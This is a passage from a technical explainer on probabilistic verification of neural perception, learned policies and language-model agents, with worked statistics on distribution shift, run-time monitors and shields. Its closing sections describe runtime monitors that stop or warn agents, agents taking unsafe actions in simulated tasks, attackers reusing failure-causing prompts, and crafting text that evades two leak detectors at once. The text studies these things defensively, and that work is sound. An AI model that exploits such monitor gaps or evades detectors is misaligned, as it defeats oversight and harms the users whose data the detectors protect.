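The methods suit different kinds of network. A bound on the size of an error is useful for an estimated position, but a yes-or-no detector is either right or wrong, so a bound on a single answer permits either no errors or all of them. The interval model uses the probabilities of right and wrong answers, which exist for any classifier.

When errors are independent, the interval model can give a tighter result than reachability analysis because it allows the errors to average out. Reachability analysis assumes that every error could be as large as its bound and in the worst direction. For example, if a system adds up 25 errors, each equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the worst-case total is 2.5, but independent errors rarely total more than 1. If the errors all have the same sign, the total does reach 2.5 in one direction or the other, and a model that assumes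 independence would be badly wrong.

The two methods also need different data. The interval model can use single images from any source, provided they are independent and typical of their bin. Conformal prediction needs complete runs with the controller the system will use. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new controller visits different states, so old runs and new ones may no longer be exchangeable. Error rates measured separately for each state remain valid, as long as they depend on the state alone.

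Complete runs also permit statistical model checking, which is simpler. If none of the racing car's 4,000 runs hit a wall, the probability of a collision is below 0.00075 at 95% confidence, however the errors depend on one another. The conformal analysis of the same system guarantees only that a run avoids the walls with 95% probability, but it also gives the region in which the car will stay, including its distance from the walls.

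The two guarantees are also different kinds of claim. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds an interval MDP from recorded runs. Its guarantee consists of two nested statements, with separate numbers for the confidence in the data and the probability of a safe run, as in FACT. The system also redraws the random part of the environment at each step, so lasting conditions such as glare must be part of the state.

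Standard conformal prediction uses a single number, α, to account for chance in both the calibration data and future runs. To guarantee that at most one run in 1,000 leaves the reachable sets, α has to be 0.001, which takes at least 8,999 calibration runs with nine equal regions. A version with two separate levels lets engineers state how confident they are that a given fraction of future runs will stay within the bounds, but it needs more data or looser bounds. With 1,000 calibration runs that each visit all nine regions, they could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs stay within the bounds, but only by setting each region's bound to the largest error recorded there.

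## What happens to the guarantee when conditions differ from the test data?

The guarantee can fail completely, because a confidence interval for an error rate applies only to the conditions in which developers collected the test data. If the system operates in different conditions, which is called distribution shift, the true error rate can be far outside the interval. More test data from the old conditions will not help. Engineers can instead verify each known condition separately, check the model against new data, or monitor the system while it runs and restrict its actions.

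### Why a pooled error rate fails

Watson and colleagues report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* how well TaxiNet, the network that guides aircraft on taxiways, works in different light. TaxiNet classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If a share w of all images is bright, the overall error rate is

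0.0875w + 0.4613(1 − w)

TaxiNet got 3,333 of the 11,108 original test images wrong on heading, an error rate of 30.0%, which implies that about 43% of the images were bright. The 95% Wilson interval for this rate is 29.2% to 30.9%. The true error rate can fall outside that interval when the share of bright images changes. It would be 42.4% at an airport that uses the system mainly at night, with only 10% of images bright, and 8.75% at an airport that uses it only in bright daylight.

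Testing on ten times as many images in the old mix would narrow the interval to between 0.297 and 0.303, still centred on 0.30. The narrower interval is easier to invalidate, because a change of 0.7 percentage points in the share of bright images moves the true rate out of it, compared with 2.3 points for the original interval.

Counting the two conditions separately avoids the problem. With an error level of 2.5% for each, the intervals are 0.079 to 0.097 for bright images and 0.447 to 0.475 for dark ones. If the engineer knows that 10% of images at the night-time airport are bright, the overall rate must be between 0.410 and 0.438, which is correct. If nobody knows the mix, the rate could be anywhere between 0.079 and 0.475.

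Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift. In control-based shift, the system visits different states but the error rates within each state stay the same, so rates estimated separately for each state remain valid. In deployment shift, the error rates within a state change. Whether a change is a deployment shift depends on what the model's states include. A larger share of dark images changes the error rates if the state includes only position and heading, but not if it also includes the light level.

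### Verifying each condition separately

Watson and colleagues build one confusion matrix, and from it one Markov chain, for each condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in bright light. For each scenario, they calculate two things from every starting state: the probability b of failing before the scenario ends, and the probabilities A of finishing it in each of the other states. For a bright scenario followed by a dark one, the failure probabilities are

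b(bright) + A(bright) · b(dark)

The first term covers failures in the bright scenario, and the second covers aircraft that survive it, taking into account where they are when it gets dark. Longer sequences work the same way.

They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and counted answers for position and heading jointly, which avoids the original analysis's assumption that the two errors are independent. The table gives the probability of failure over two scenarios of 20 steps each. In the pooled model, the lighting at each step is chosen at random from the original mix.

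| Light | Starts in the centre, heading straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

From a central start, the pooled figure is ten times the correct value for an aircraft that stays in bright light and a little over half the correct value for one that stays in the dark. These figures understate the difference in bright light, because they assume that the aircraft starts as described with probability only 0.9 and otherwise starts in the worst possible state. If the aircraft is certain to start in the centre and heading straight, the published figures imply that it fails in bright light with probability at most about 0.01, while the pooled model gives at least 0.23.

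The confusion matrices suggest why. For an aircraft in the centre and heading straight, TaxiNet gave the right position but a heading of "left" for 44 bright images and 621 dark ones. In the original analysis, this mistake was usually the first step towards leaving the taxiway.

The second case study is a simulated F1Tenth racing car with a laser scanner, like the one in the previous section. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straights, and a failure is a collision or taking too long. The study has no pooled analysis for comparison, but its results show that the order of conditions matters. From a good start, the car fails with probability 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. The failure probability rises to 0.514 over a right turn, two straights and a left turn, even with only one left turn. The straights evidently leave the car in positions from which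 the network and controller handle a left turn badly.

If the sequence is unknown, a proof rule can bound the failure probability. The engineer looks for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and the systems that survive it are again distributed in a way that belongs to the set. Any k scenarios in any order then fail with probability at most

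1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The smallest published ε for TaxiNet in changing light is 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.97 for ten. For the car, ε is 0.74 with all three kinds of segment and 0.13 without left turns. An ε of 0.13 still gives a bound of 0.43 for four segments, whereas the exact calculation for a right turn, two straights and another right turn gives 0.06. The rule is more useful when one condition is almost safe, as with TaxiNet in bright light alone, where ε can be as low as 0.01.

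Analysing the scenarios took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for the car, and combining them afterwards takes almost no time. By contrast, running PRISM on 64 bright scenarios as one long model took eight minutes.

All these probabilities are point estimates. An engineer could add confidence intervals to each confusion matrix, but they would be wider because each matrix uses fewer images. Splitting the images equally between two conditions makes each interval about 41% wider, and keeping the same overall confidence level across more intervals brings the increase to roughly 50%.

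The rule covers any order of the conditions on the list, provided that each lasts for its full 20 steps and its images are typical. It does not cover fog if nobody collected images in fog. It also does not automatically cover dusk. TaxiNet's error rates at dusk may not lie between those for bright and dark images, because a low sun shining into the camera could make them worse than either. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work.

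### Checking the model against new data

Peper and colleagues build an interval MDP from the original data and verify it, then use data from the new environment to estimate how plausible it is that the model still applies. Their method does not require anyone to specify the shift in advance.

The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals. For an outcome that occurred k times in n trials and an error level α, the lower end is the outcome probability at which k or more occurrences would have a chance of α/2, and the upper end is the outcome probability at which k or fewer would. If k is zero, the lower end is zero. For 3 errors in 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.0062 to 0.0852. It is slightly wider than the Wilson interval of 0.0103 to 0.0845 because its coverage is guaranteed.

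The whole method has three steps:

1. Divide the true states and the network's estimates into tiles. For each tile of true states, calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate. Then work out which tiles the system could reach next, given the known controller and dynamics.
2. Ask PRISM for the lowest probability of a safe run that the interval MDP allows. Call it 1 − β.
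3. Collect runs in the new environment. For each tile, combine the new counts with a uniform prior to obtain a posterior distribution for the error rates. The share of this distribution that lies inside the intervals from step 1 is the tile's conformance, 1 − γ.

Suppose the interval for a tile is 0.0062 to 0.0852, as above, and the network makes 2 errors on 50 new images. The posterior probability that the new error rate lies inside the interval is 82%. With 6 errors, it is 14%. With no new images, it is 8%, the width of the interval, so low conformance can mean either that conditions have changed or that there are too few new images. More data from the original environment can also lower conformance by narrowing the interval that the new rate must fall in.

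The theorem combines the two probabilities:

P( P(a run in the new environment is safe) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − γ

The printed version names the original system in the inner probability, but the article's introduction makes clear that it should be the new one. The inner probability refers to future runs. The outer one describes how plausible it is, given the new data and the prior, that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals, so it is a Bayesian probability, unlike the confidence level of a FACT interval. The original confidence level affects the widths of the intervals but does not appear in the final statement, which holds even if the intervals were wrong for the original environment.

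The theorem requires the error rates in all the tiles to be inside their intervals at once, and the method does not calculate the probability of this. This probability can't be higher than the lowest conformance of any tile, which Peper and colleagues describe as the conservative choice for 1 − γ, and with many tiles it is usually much lower. Their experiments use the median, which would be unchanged if almost half the tiles had a conformance of zero. Claiming 95% for a model with 576 tiles would require the individual values of γ to add up to at most 0.05, so the average tile would need a conformance of 99.991%.

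Step 1 has a similar gap because it divides α among the estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. The mountain car model from the previous section has 1,008 tiles with 11 possible estimates each. Dividing α among all of these estimates would make the intervals about 60% wider.

The first experiment uses an artificial system that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. PRISM verified a success probability of at least 0.69 from the corner farthest from the target and 0.84 from the closest starting point tested. For validation, Peper and colleagues used four data sets from the original environment and ten from environments in which they had added a constant error to the estimates:

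| Environment | Added error | Share of successful runs | Median conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

The median separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy, since at least 49% of the runs failed and counting those failures would also have revealed the shift. The comparison leaves out added errors between 0 and 2.45 because the success rates there did not clearly contradict the model, but a designer would most need help in those cases. The results also confirm that the median is no substitute for the joint probability. Even in the unchanged environment, half the tiles had a conformance of at most 0.78. If the runs visited 100 tiles, the probability that all of them conformed was at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million.

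Tile size creates a trade-off. Shrinking the tiles from 1.0 to 0.75 units raised the verified success probability from 0.036 to 0.695 but lowered the median conformance from 0.46 to 0.31.

For the mountain car, PRISM verified a probability of 0.9991 of reaching the goal when the car starts well up the hill, at or near top speed and a few steps from the goal, rather than in the valley. The validation images had the same level of noise as the original images, so this experiment did not test a shift in conditions.

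The approach can detect any shift that affects the new data. It assumes that future conditions will resemble the new data and that the vehicle's dynamics have not changed. Only the prior remains for tiles the new runs never visited. An engineer with enough new data could also discard the old intervals, build new ones and verify the model again, which gives an ordinary confidence statement for the new environment.

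### Re-estimating error rates during operation

A system can repeat this process while it runs. Verification is usually quick enough, because a property expression takes milliseconds to evaluate and an interval model takes seconds to analyse. The difficulty is finding out which of the network's answers were wrong. A client can immediately detect that a service call has timed out, but an aircraft that relies on a camera for its position has nothing to check the network's estimate against at that moment. The correct answer may come later, for example from a recorded satellite position or from a closer view of the same obstacle.

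Without correct answers to compare against, the system can still monitor indirect signs of change. For example, about 18% of TaxiNet's test images failed its run-time check. If 40% fail on a particular evening, conditions have probably changed, but the new error rate remains unknown.

When the correct answers are available, E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, proposed in the 1950s, detects large changes quickly. To detect a change from bright to dark images, the test keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Each wrong heading adds ln(0.4613/0.0875), or 1.66, and each correct one subtracts 0.53. The total stays near zero on bright images. On dark images, it rises by an average of 0.48 per image, so it passes an alarm threshold of 6.9 after about 15 images. With this threshold, false alarms on bright images occur on average no more than once per 1,000 images.

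Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 8.75% to 12%, a test designed for that change needs more than 1,000 images to reach the same threshold, by which time a false alarm is about as likely. These figures assume independent errors; runs of similar frames would cause more false alarms.

After an alarm, the system has to discard the old counts and start counting again. It should also exclude the images that triggered the alarm, because they contain an unusually high share of errors. If the next 30 images include 14 errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.28 to 0.66, which is probably too wide to verify anything useful. Until the interval is narrow enough, the system has no valid guarantee and needs a cautious fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to the pilot.

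Re-estimation does not require a list of conditions or data from them in advance, but a new condition must last long enough for the system to detect and measure it, and the system must stay safe in the meantime. Collecting fifteen images takes up three-quarters of one of the 20-step scenarios above.

### Restricting actions with a shield

A shield can act before new error rates are available. Scarbro and Mangal model the system as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose controller cannot see the true state, only an observation that depends on it. Here the observation is the network's output. In an interval POMDP, the probability of each observation is known only to lie in an interval, and the shield accounts for all the beliefs about the true state that these intervals allow.

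In their two-state example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 allows it, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it. With many states, finding the exact range is too slow, so the shield solves linear optimisation problems that give a slightly larger range. The larger range can block additional actions but never allows an unsafe one.

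The guarantee has two levels. Let c be the required probability that an action is acceptable, and g the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in the safe set of states. If the test data are independent, then with 95% confidence in those data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(c · g)ᴴ

In the test problems, g is 1. With c = 0.95, the bound for TaxiNet over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, while 66% to 73% of simulated runs avoided failure. A bound of 0.99 would require c = 0.9995, and a network as unreliable as TaxiNet rarely justifies that much certainty.

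The shield also makes the system less useful, because a run gets stuck when the shield blocks every action. The table compares this shield with a simpler one that uses point estimates, over 200 simulated TaxiNet runs. Each row uses the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

| Error rates in the simulation | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random within the intervals | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
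| Random within the intervals | Point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Chosen to cause failures | Intervals | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Chosen to cause failures | Point estimates | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |

The advantage of about ten percentage points in failure rate is uncertain. In further TaxiNet experiments with different interval widths, the lowest failure rates under adverse conditions were 27% with intervals and 29.5% with point estimates. The interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, compared with 0.5% for the point-estimate shield. On a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produce only three observations, the interval shield reduced failures from 16% to 5.5% but got stuck in about 80% of runs.

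Each decision took 83 milliseconds for TaxiNet's 16 states, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for the shield with point estimates. The calculation was impractical for the problems with 82 and 344 states. A faster version that samples possible beliefs works at those sizes but has no guarantee.

Scarbro and Mangal argue that the intervals make the shield robust to deployment shift, but this holds only if every error rate stays inside its interval, as it did in all their simulations. The intervals measure sampling error, so their width is unrelated to how much conditions might change. Collecting more test data narrows them, which reduces the amount of shift they cover.

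An engineer can widen the intervals to cover several known conditions, but the network's answers then give weaker evidence about the state. Suppose a network must distinguish two equally likely states, with the same error rate in each. If this rate is at most 0.097, as it is for headings in bright light, one answer raises the probability of the indicated state to at least 0.90. If the interval must also cover dark images, the error rate could be as high as 0.475, and one answer is then guaranteed to raise the probability only to 0.525. A shield that relied on such answers would block nearly every action that is safe in only one of the states.

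### Conditions that nobody sampled

Engineers can sometimes bound how often conditions without test data occur, even though no calculation can provide an error rate for those conditions. If the records of 2,995 independently selected flights show only conditions for which the developers have test data, then with 95% confidence, the share of flights in other conditions is below 0.001. Even if the system failed on every such flight, these flights would add at most 0.001 to its overall failure probability. Engineers can add this 0.001 to the verified bound for the known conditions, as long as the error levels of the two bounds sum to at most α.

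This requires records that reveal unfamiliar conditions, including ones that affect the network but a person might not notice. The records must also be representative of future flights, so an airline that moves the system to a snowier airport would need records from there.

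## Can the same approach verify learned policies and language-model agents?

Probabilistic model checking can verify a trained policy if the engineer has a model of the policy's environment. With small neural networks, this works even when the environment's states are continuous. Model checking can also verify a Markov chain whose transition probabilities come from a trained model, but only by assuming that model's predictions are correct. For language-model agents, researchers have built Markov chains from logged runs, but there is little evidence so far that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

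### Checking a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed strategy, so it turns an MDP into a Markov chain. If it picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to t with probability

P(s, t) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, t)

For example, the retry probability of 0.1 in the service call could be the output of a neural network that decides what to do after a timeout.

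A policy of this kind is easier to model than a network that interprets camera images, because its input is the state itself. The engineer can run the policy on every state of the model and record its action probabilities, so this step needs no test data and has no sampling error.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connected trained policies to Storm in this way. While Storm builds the chain, the tool queries the policy in each new state and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to. This can save a lot of memory. With three actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, ten steps can lead to about 60 million different states in the full MDP, but at most 1,024 under a policy that picks one action per state.

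*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies COOL-MC to policies that choose treatments for sepsis in intensive care. The patient model has only hundreds of states, so PRISM or Storm could analyse it without any policy. The tool's main contribution was explaining the policy. Removing one patient feature from the policy's input reduced the survival probability more than removing any other, and a separate test ranked the same feature as the most important in 93.4% of states.

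The policy's action probabilities are exact, but the patient model's transition probabilities are estimates from hospital records, and training on them adds a bias. Suppose ten treatments all have a true survival rate of 0.80, and the records contain 100 patients for each. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.86 on average. A policy trained on these estimates picks the treatment with the highest one, and the model checker reports that estimate as the survival probability. Simultaneous intervals for all ten treatments would avoid the error, as they did for the client that chose between two services.

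Some policies choose at random between actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) includes in the chain every action the policy might choose, with its probability, and describes earlier work that always took the most probable action. Taking only the most probable action can badly distort the result. If the client in the service call retries with probability 0.6, the calls fail with probability 0.013. If the model includes only the most probable action, the client always retries and the calculated failure probability is zero.

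### Policies that act on continuous states

A vehicle's speed and position are real numbers, so a model of it has infinitely many states. An engineer can group them into regions, but a policy may brake with probability 0.1 in one corner of a region and 0.9 in another. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent this variation with an interval MDP. They build it as follows:

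1. Start with the region of permitted starting states.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each action anywhere in the region.
3. If the limits for any action are further apart than a chosen threshold, split the region and repeat step 2 for each part.
4. For each action, calculate a region that contains every possible next state, and continue from there until the model covers k steps.

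PRISM then finds the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps.

Step 2 is possible because each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. A yes-or-no variable records which case applies, and everything else is linear, so standard optimisers can find the largest and smallest value of each final output over the region. Softmax then converts the outputs into probabilities, giving action a the probability e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b), where z(a) is the output for action a and the sum is over all actions b.

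Suppose there are two actions, and within a region the output for the first is between 0 and 1 and the output for the second is between 0 and 0.5. The first action's probability is highest, at 0.73, when its output is 1 and the other is 0, and lowest, at 0.38, when its output is 0 and the other is 0.5. These limits are 0.35 apart, so a threshold of 0.33 would require splitting the region again. The limits may also be wider than necessary, because the region may contain no state that produces both extreme outputs at once.

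The result is a valid upper bound because PRISM takes the worst case over a set of behaviors that includes everything the real system can do. Wherever the vehicle is in a region, the policy's actual probabilities lie within that region's limits, and the next state lies in one of the regions from step 4. The bound needs no confidence level because the limits describe how much the policy varies within a region and are not estimated from data.

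Bacci and Parker tested the method on three simulated systems: a ball that must keep bouncing, a car that must not hit the car in front, and a pendulum that must stay close enough to upright to recover. The networks had two hidden layers with 32 or 64 neurons each. To save time, the program can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows some of the results for each system.

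| System | Steps | Shape of regions | Threshold | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
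| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The upper bound on the failure probability depends heavily on the settings. For the ball, the method proves that failure is impossible within 20 steps when it uses octagons, but gives a bound of only 0.63 when it uses rectangles. A high bound may therefore result from a coarse model instead of a bad policy, and the method gives no lower bound that would tell the two apart.

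The horizons are also short, typically the longest that the program could handle within three hours. The car can start 3 metres behind the other at 32 metres per second, while the car in front drives at 28. It can brake by only 1 metre per second squared, so it would need a gap of at least 8 metres to slow to the other car's speed in time, and it will crash whatever the policy does. Even with full braking, it crashes after about 0.84 seconds. A bound of 0.031 for every starting state can be correct only because the seven steps end before then.

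Simulating the policy would take much less computation. If 2,995 simulated runs all avoided a crash, the crash probability would be below 0.001 at 95% confidence. But that probability would be an average over randomly drawn starting states, and a crash could still be likely from a few of them. Bacci and Parker's bound applies to every permitted starting state.

In their model, only the policy's choices are random. If the environment also had random events whose probabilities were estimated from counts, an engineer could include both kinds of interval in the same interval MDP. The bound would then hold at the confidence level of the intervals estimated from counts.

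### Transition probabilities that a trained model predicts

Sometimes the learned component supplies the chain's probabilities. A hospital may use a trained model to predict how likely a patient is to survive, given their age and sex, and feed the prediction into a Markov chain of the patient's later health, so the chain's probabilities vary between patients. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) calculates the best and worst values of a property over a set of inputs, such as all patients over 65.

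Let x be the input, π the probabilities of the starting states, P the matrix of transition probabilities, r the reward in each state, and v the expected total reward from each state. A discount factor λ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The problem is to

maximise (or minimise) Σᵢ πᵢ · vᵢ

subject to v = r + λPv

where π, P and r follow from the trained model's predictions for x, and x may be any permitted input. Similar formulations cover the probability of reaching a state and the expected time to reach it. Unlike FACT, the method does not derive a property expression. It leaves the chain's equations in the problem as constraints.

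The product Pv makes the problem hard because both P and v are unknown. General-purpose solvers can find the global optimum of such a bilinear problem, but they may take very long unless they start with good bounds on the unknowns. To get these bounds, Maaz and Chan first find the range of each prediction over the permitted inputs, then convert these ranges into bounds on π, P and r, and finally derive bounds on v. For example, if every reward is between 0 and 100 and λ is 0.97, no state can have a value above 100 / (1 − 0.97), or about 3,333.

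Using only the ranges of the predictions, as an interval Markov chain does, would be simpler but less precise. Suppose a client fails only if two servers both time out, and the timeouts are independent. A trained model predicts timeout probabilities of 0.02 + 0.06x and 0.08 − 0.06x, where x is the first server's share of the traffic. Both predictions range from 0.02 to 0.08, so the ranges alone give a failure probability between 0.0004 and 0.0064. But both predictions depend on the same x, so when one rises the other falls, and the true range is 0.0016 to 0.0025.

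In tests on randomly generated problems, Maaz and Chan compared their method with running the commercial solver Gurobi directly:

| Trained model | Gurobi alone | With the added limits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees of depth 6 | 82.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Decision trees of depth 8 | 665.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Neural networks, one hidden layer | Always timed out | Solved every problem |
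| Neural networks, two hidden layers | Always timed out | Solved most, but often timed out with 20 neurons per layer |

Nearly all of the gain came from the simple limits on v. In another test, with trees of depth 8, adding these limits cut the typical time from 282 seconds to 1.85 seconds. A more elaborate step that tightens the limits made no measurable difference (1.89 seconds).

Their case study concerns the outcomes of cardiac arrests outside hospital. A decision tree trained on Canadian records predicts each patient's condition at discharge, and a 20-state chain converts this into a monetary value for the health outcome. The best value for any man was about 50% higher than the best for any woman. These values come from the most favourable combination of inputs for each sex, so the gap between averages may be different. The case is easier than the general problem because only the starting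 probabilities depend on the patient. Each state's value is therefore a constant, and the solver only has to find the best branch of the tree.

The calculated range covers differences between inputs but not errors in the trained model, because the method takes the model's predictions as given. A decision tree's prediction for a patient is the share of training patients in the same final group, or leaf, who had the outcome. If 10 of 50 patients in a leaf survived, the prediction is 0.20, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.11 to 0.33. A search for the best value also tends to select a leaf whose patients happened to do unusually well.

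An engineer could add this uncertainty by counting outcomes for new patients in each leaf and computing simultaneous confidence intervals for the leaves. A tree of depth 8 has up to 256 leaves, so each interval would be nearly twice as wide as a single 95% interval. The intervals would apply to the average patient in each leaf. A neural network has no leaves to group patients, so the engineer would have to define the groups.

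### Markov chains from agents' logs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a command, and receives the result. Its behaviour can vary between runs even with the same instructions, so a Markov chain is a natural way to model it. But there is little evidence on how well this works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, includes only one study of probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025).

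Their system monitors an agent while it runs. Experts first write yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. The system counts transitions between states in recorded runs, and PRISM calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

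In tests on simulated household tasks, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns if the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

These figures show that the warnings are useful, but not that the probabilities are accurate. Stopping the agent prevented most unsafe runs, but also more than four-fifths of successful ones. In a separate test on driving software without a language model, a threshold of 0.5 produced false alarms in 75% of safe cases.

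Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task and gave no interval for the predicted probabilities. In their illustration of a learned chain, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from one state. The 95% Wilson interval for the probability of turning on the stove from that state is 0.12 to 0.23, even if the transitions are independent. They calculated that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to put every prediction within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, counting unsafe runs directly would take only 185 runs for the same precision, but it would give one probability for the whole task instead of one for each state.

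With so few runs, predictions also depend on how the program treats transitions that never occurred. The program adds one imaginary observation to every permitted transition. If the agent visits a state once in each of 30 runs, and four transitions are permitted, an unsafe transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34. After four such states in a row, the predicted probability of staying safe is 0.887. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would then intervene, although no recorded run was unsafe.

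*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does provide intervals. Its program, TraceToChain, automatically groups similar steps into states, then calculates Bayesian credible intervals and a second set of intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs. It solves the chain's equations itself, without PRISM or Storm. After fitting chains to 200 runs for each of seven agent designs, it predicted what share of 200 further runs would succeed within a given number of steps. The largest error was 0.053, about what sampling error alone would produce. But all these runs were simulated from Markov chains, so the test shows only that the program can recover a chain when one exists.

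### Long histories, new versions and hostile prompts

A language model's next action can depend on anything in its prompt, including text from many steps earlier. Two runs in the same state of the chain may therefore continue differently, for example if only one agent has read a misleading instruction. One solution is to use the model as a policy that sees only the current state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this and checks the resulting chain with Storm. The result applies only to agents that choose each action from the current state alone.

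Another solution is to test for memory, which TraceToChain does by comparing its chain with one whose transitions also depend on the previous state. In 15 sets of simulated runs with such a memory, this comparison detected it every time, while a check of how long successful runs took never did. Neither check tests for the influence of states before the previous one.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses states that include some of the agent's history. A language model sorts the agent's steps into categories, and an algorithm merges two histories into one state only if what follows them looks similar. The paper uses 20 runs per task. In one learned chain, the agent succeeded immediately after a certain discovery in 30% of cases. Even if all 20 runs reached that point, the 95% interval would be 15% to 52%. The algorithm also uses the same runs to choose the states and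 count transitions, which the interval formula does not account for. An engineer could avoid this by choosing the states on one set of runs and counting transitions on another.

Repeated attempts at one task can also be correlated, like the detector's five observations of one obstacle. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, the probability that at least one of five attempts at a randomly chosen task succeeds is 0.5. It would be 0.97 if the attempts were independent and each had a 0.5 chance of success.

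Developers also replace language models often, and the old counts may not describe the new version. Collecting new counts would take 530 or more runs per task after every update. ProbGuard's warnings change the agent's behaviour too. The chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so its predictions may be inaccurate after the first warning.

Hostile prompts are harder to handle because an attacker doesn't choose at random. If one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure, tests on typical prompts will correctly measure a failure rate of 0.001, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it every time. An MDP can represent the attacker's choice between known kinds of prompt, with separate counts for each kind, but it gives no bound for a kind that nobody has tested.

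Several safeguards may fail together. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper limits on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the safeguards' errors are correlated. For example, if private data leaks only when two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases, the upper limit is 1%. The limit is only as reliable as those miss rates, and an attacker may be able to raise them by writing text that both detectors miss.
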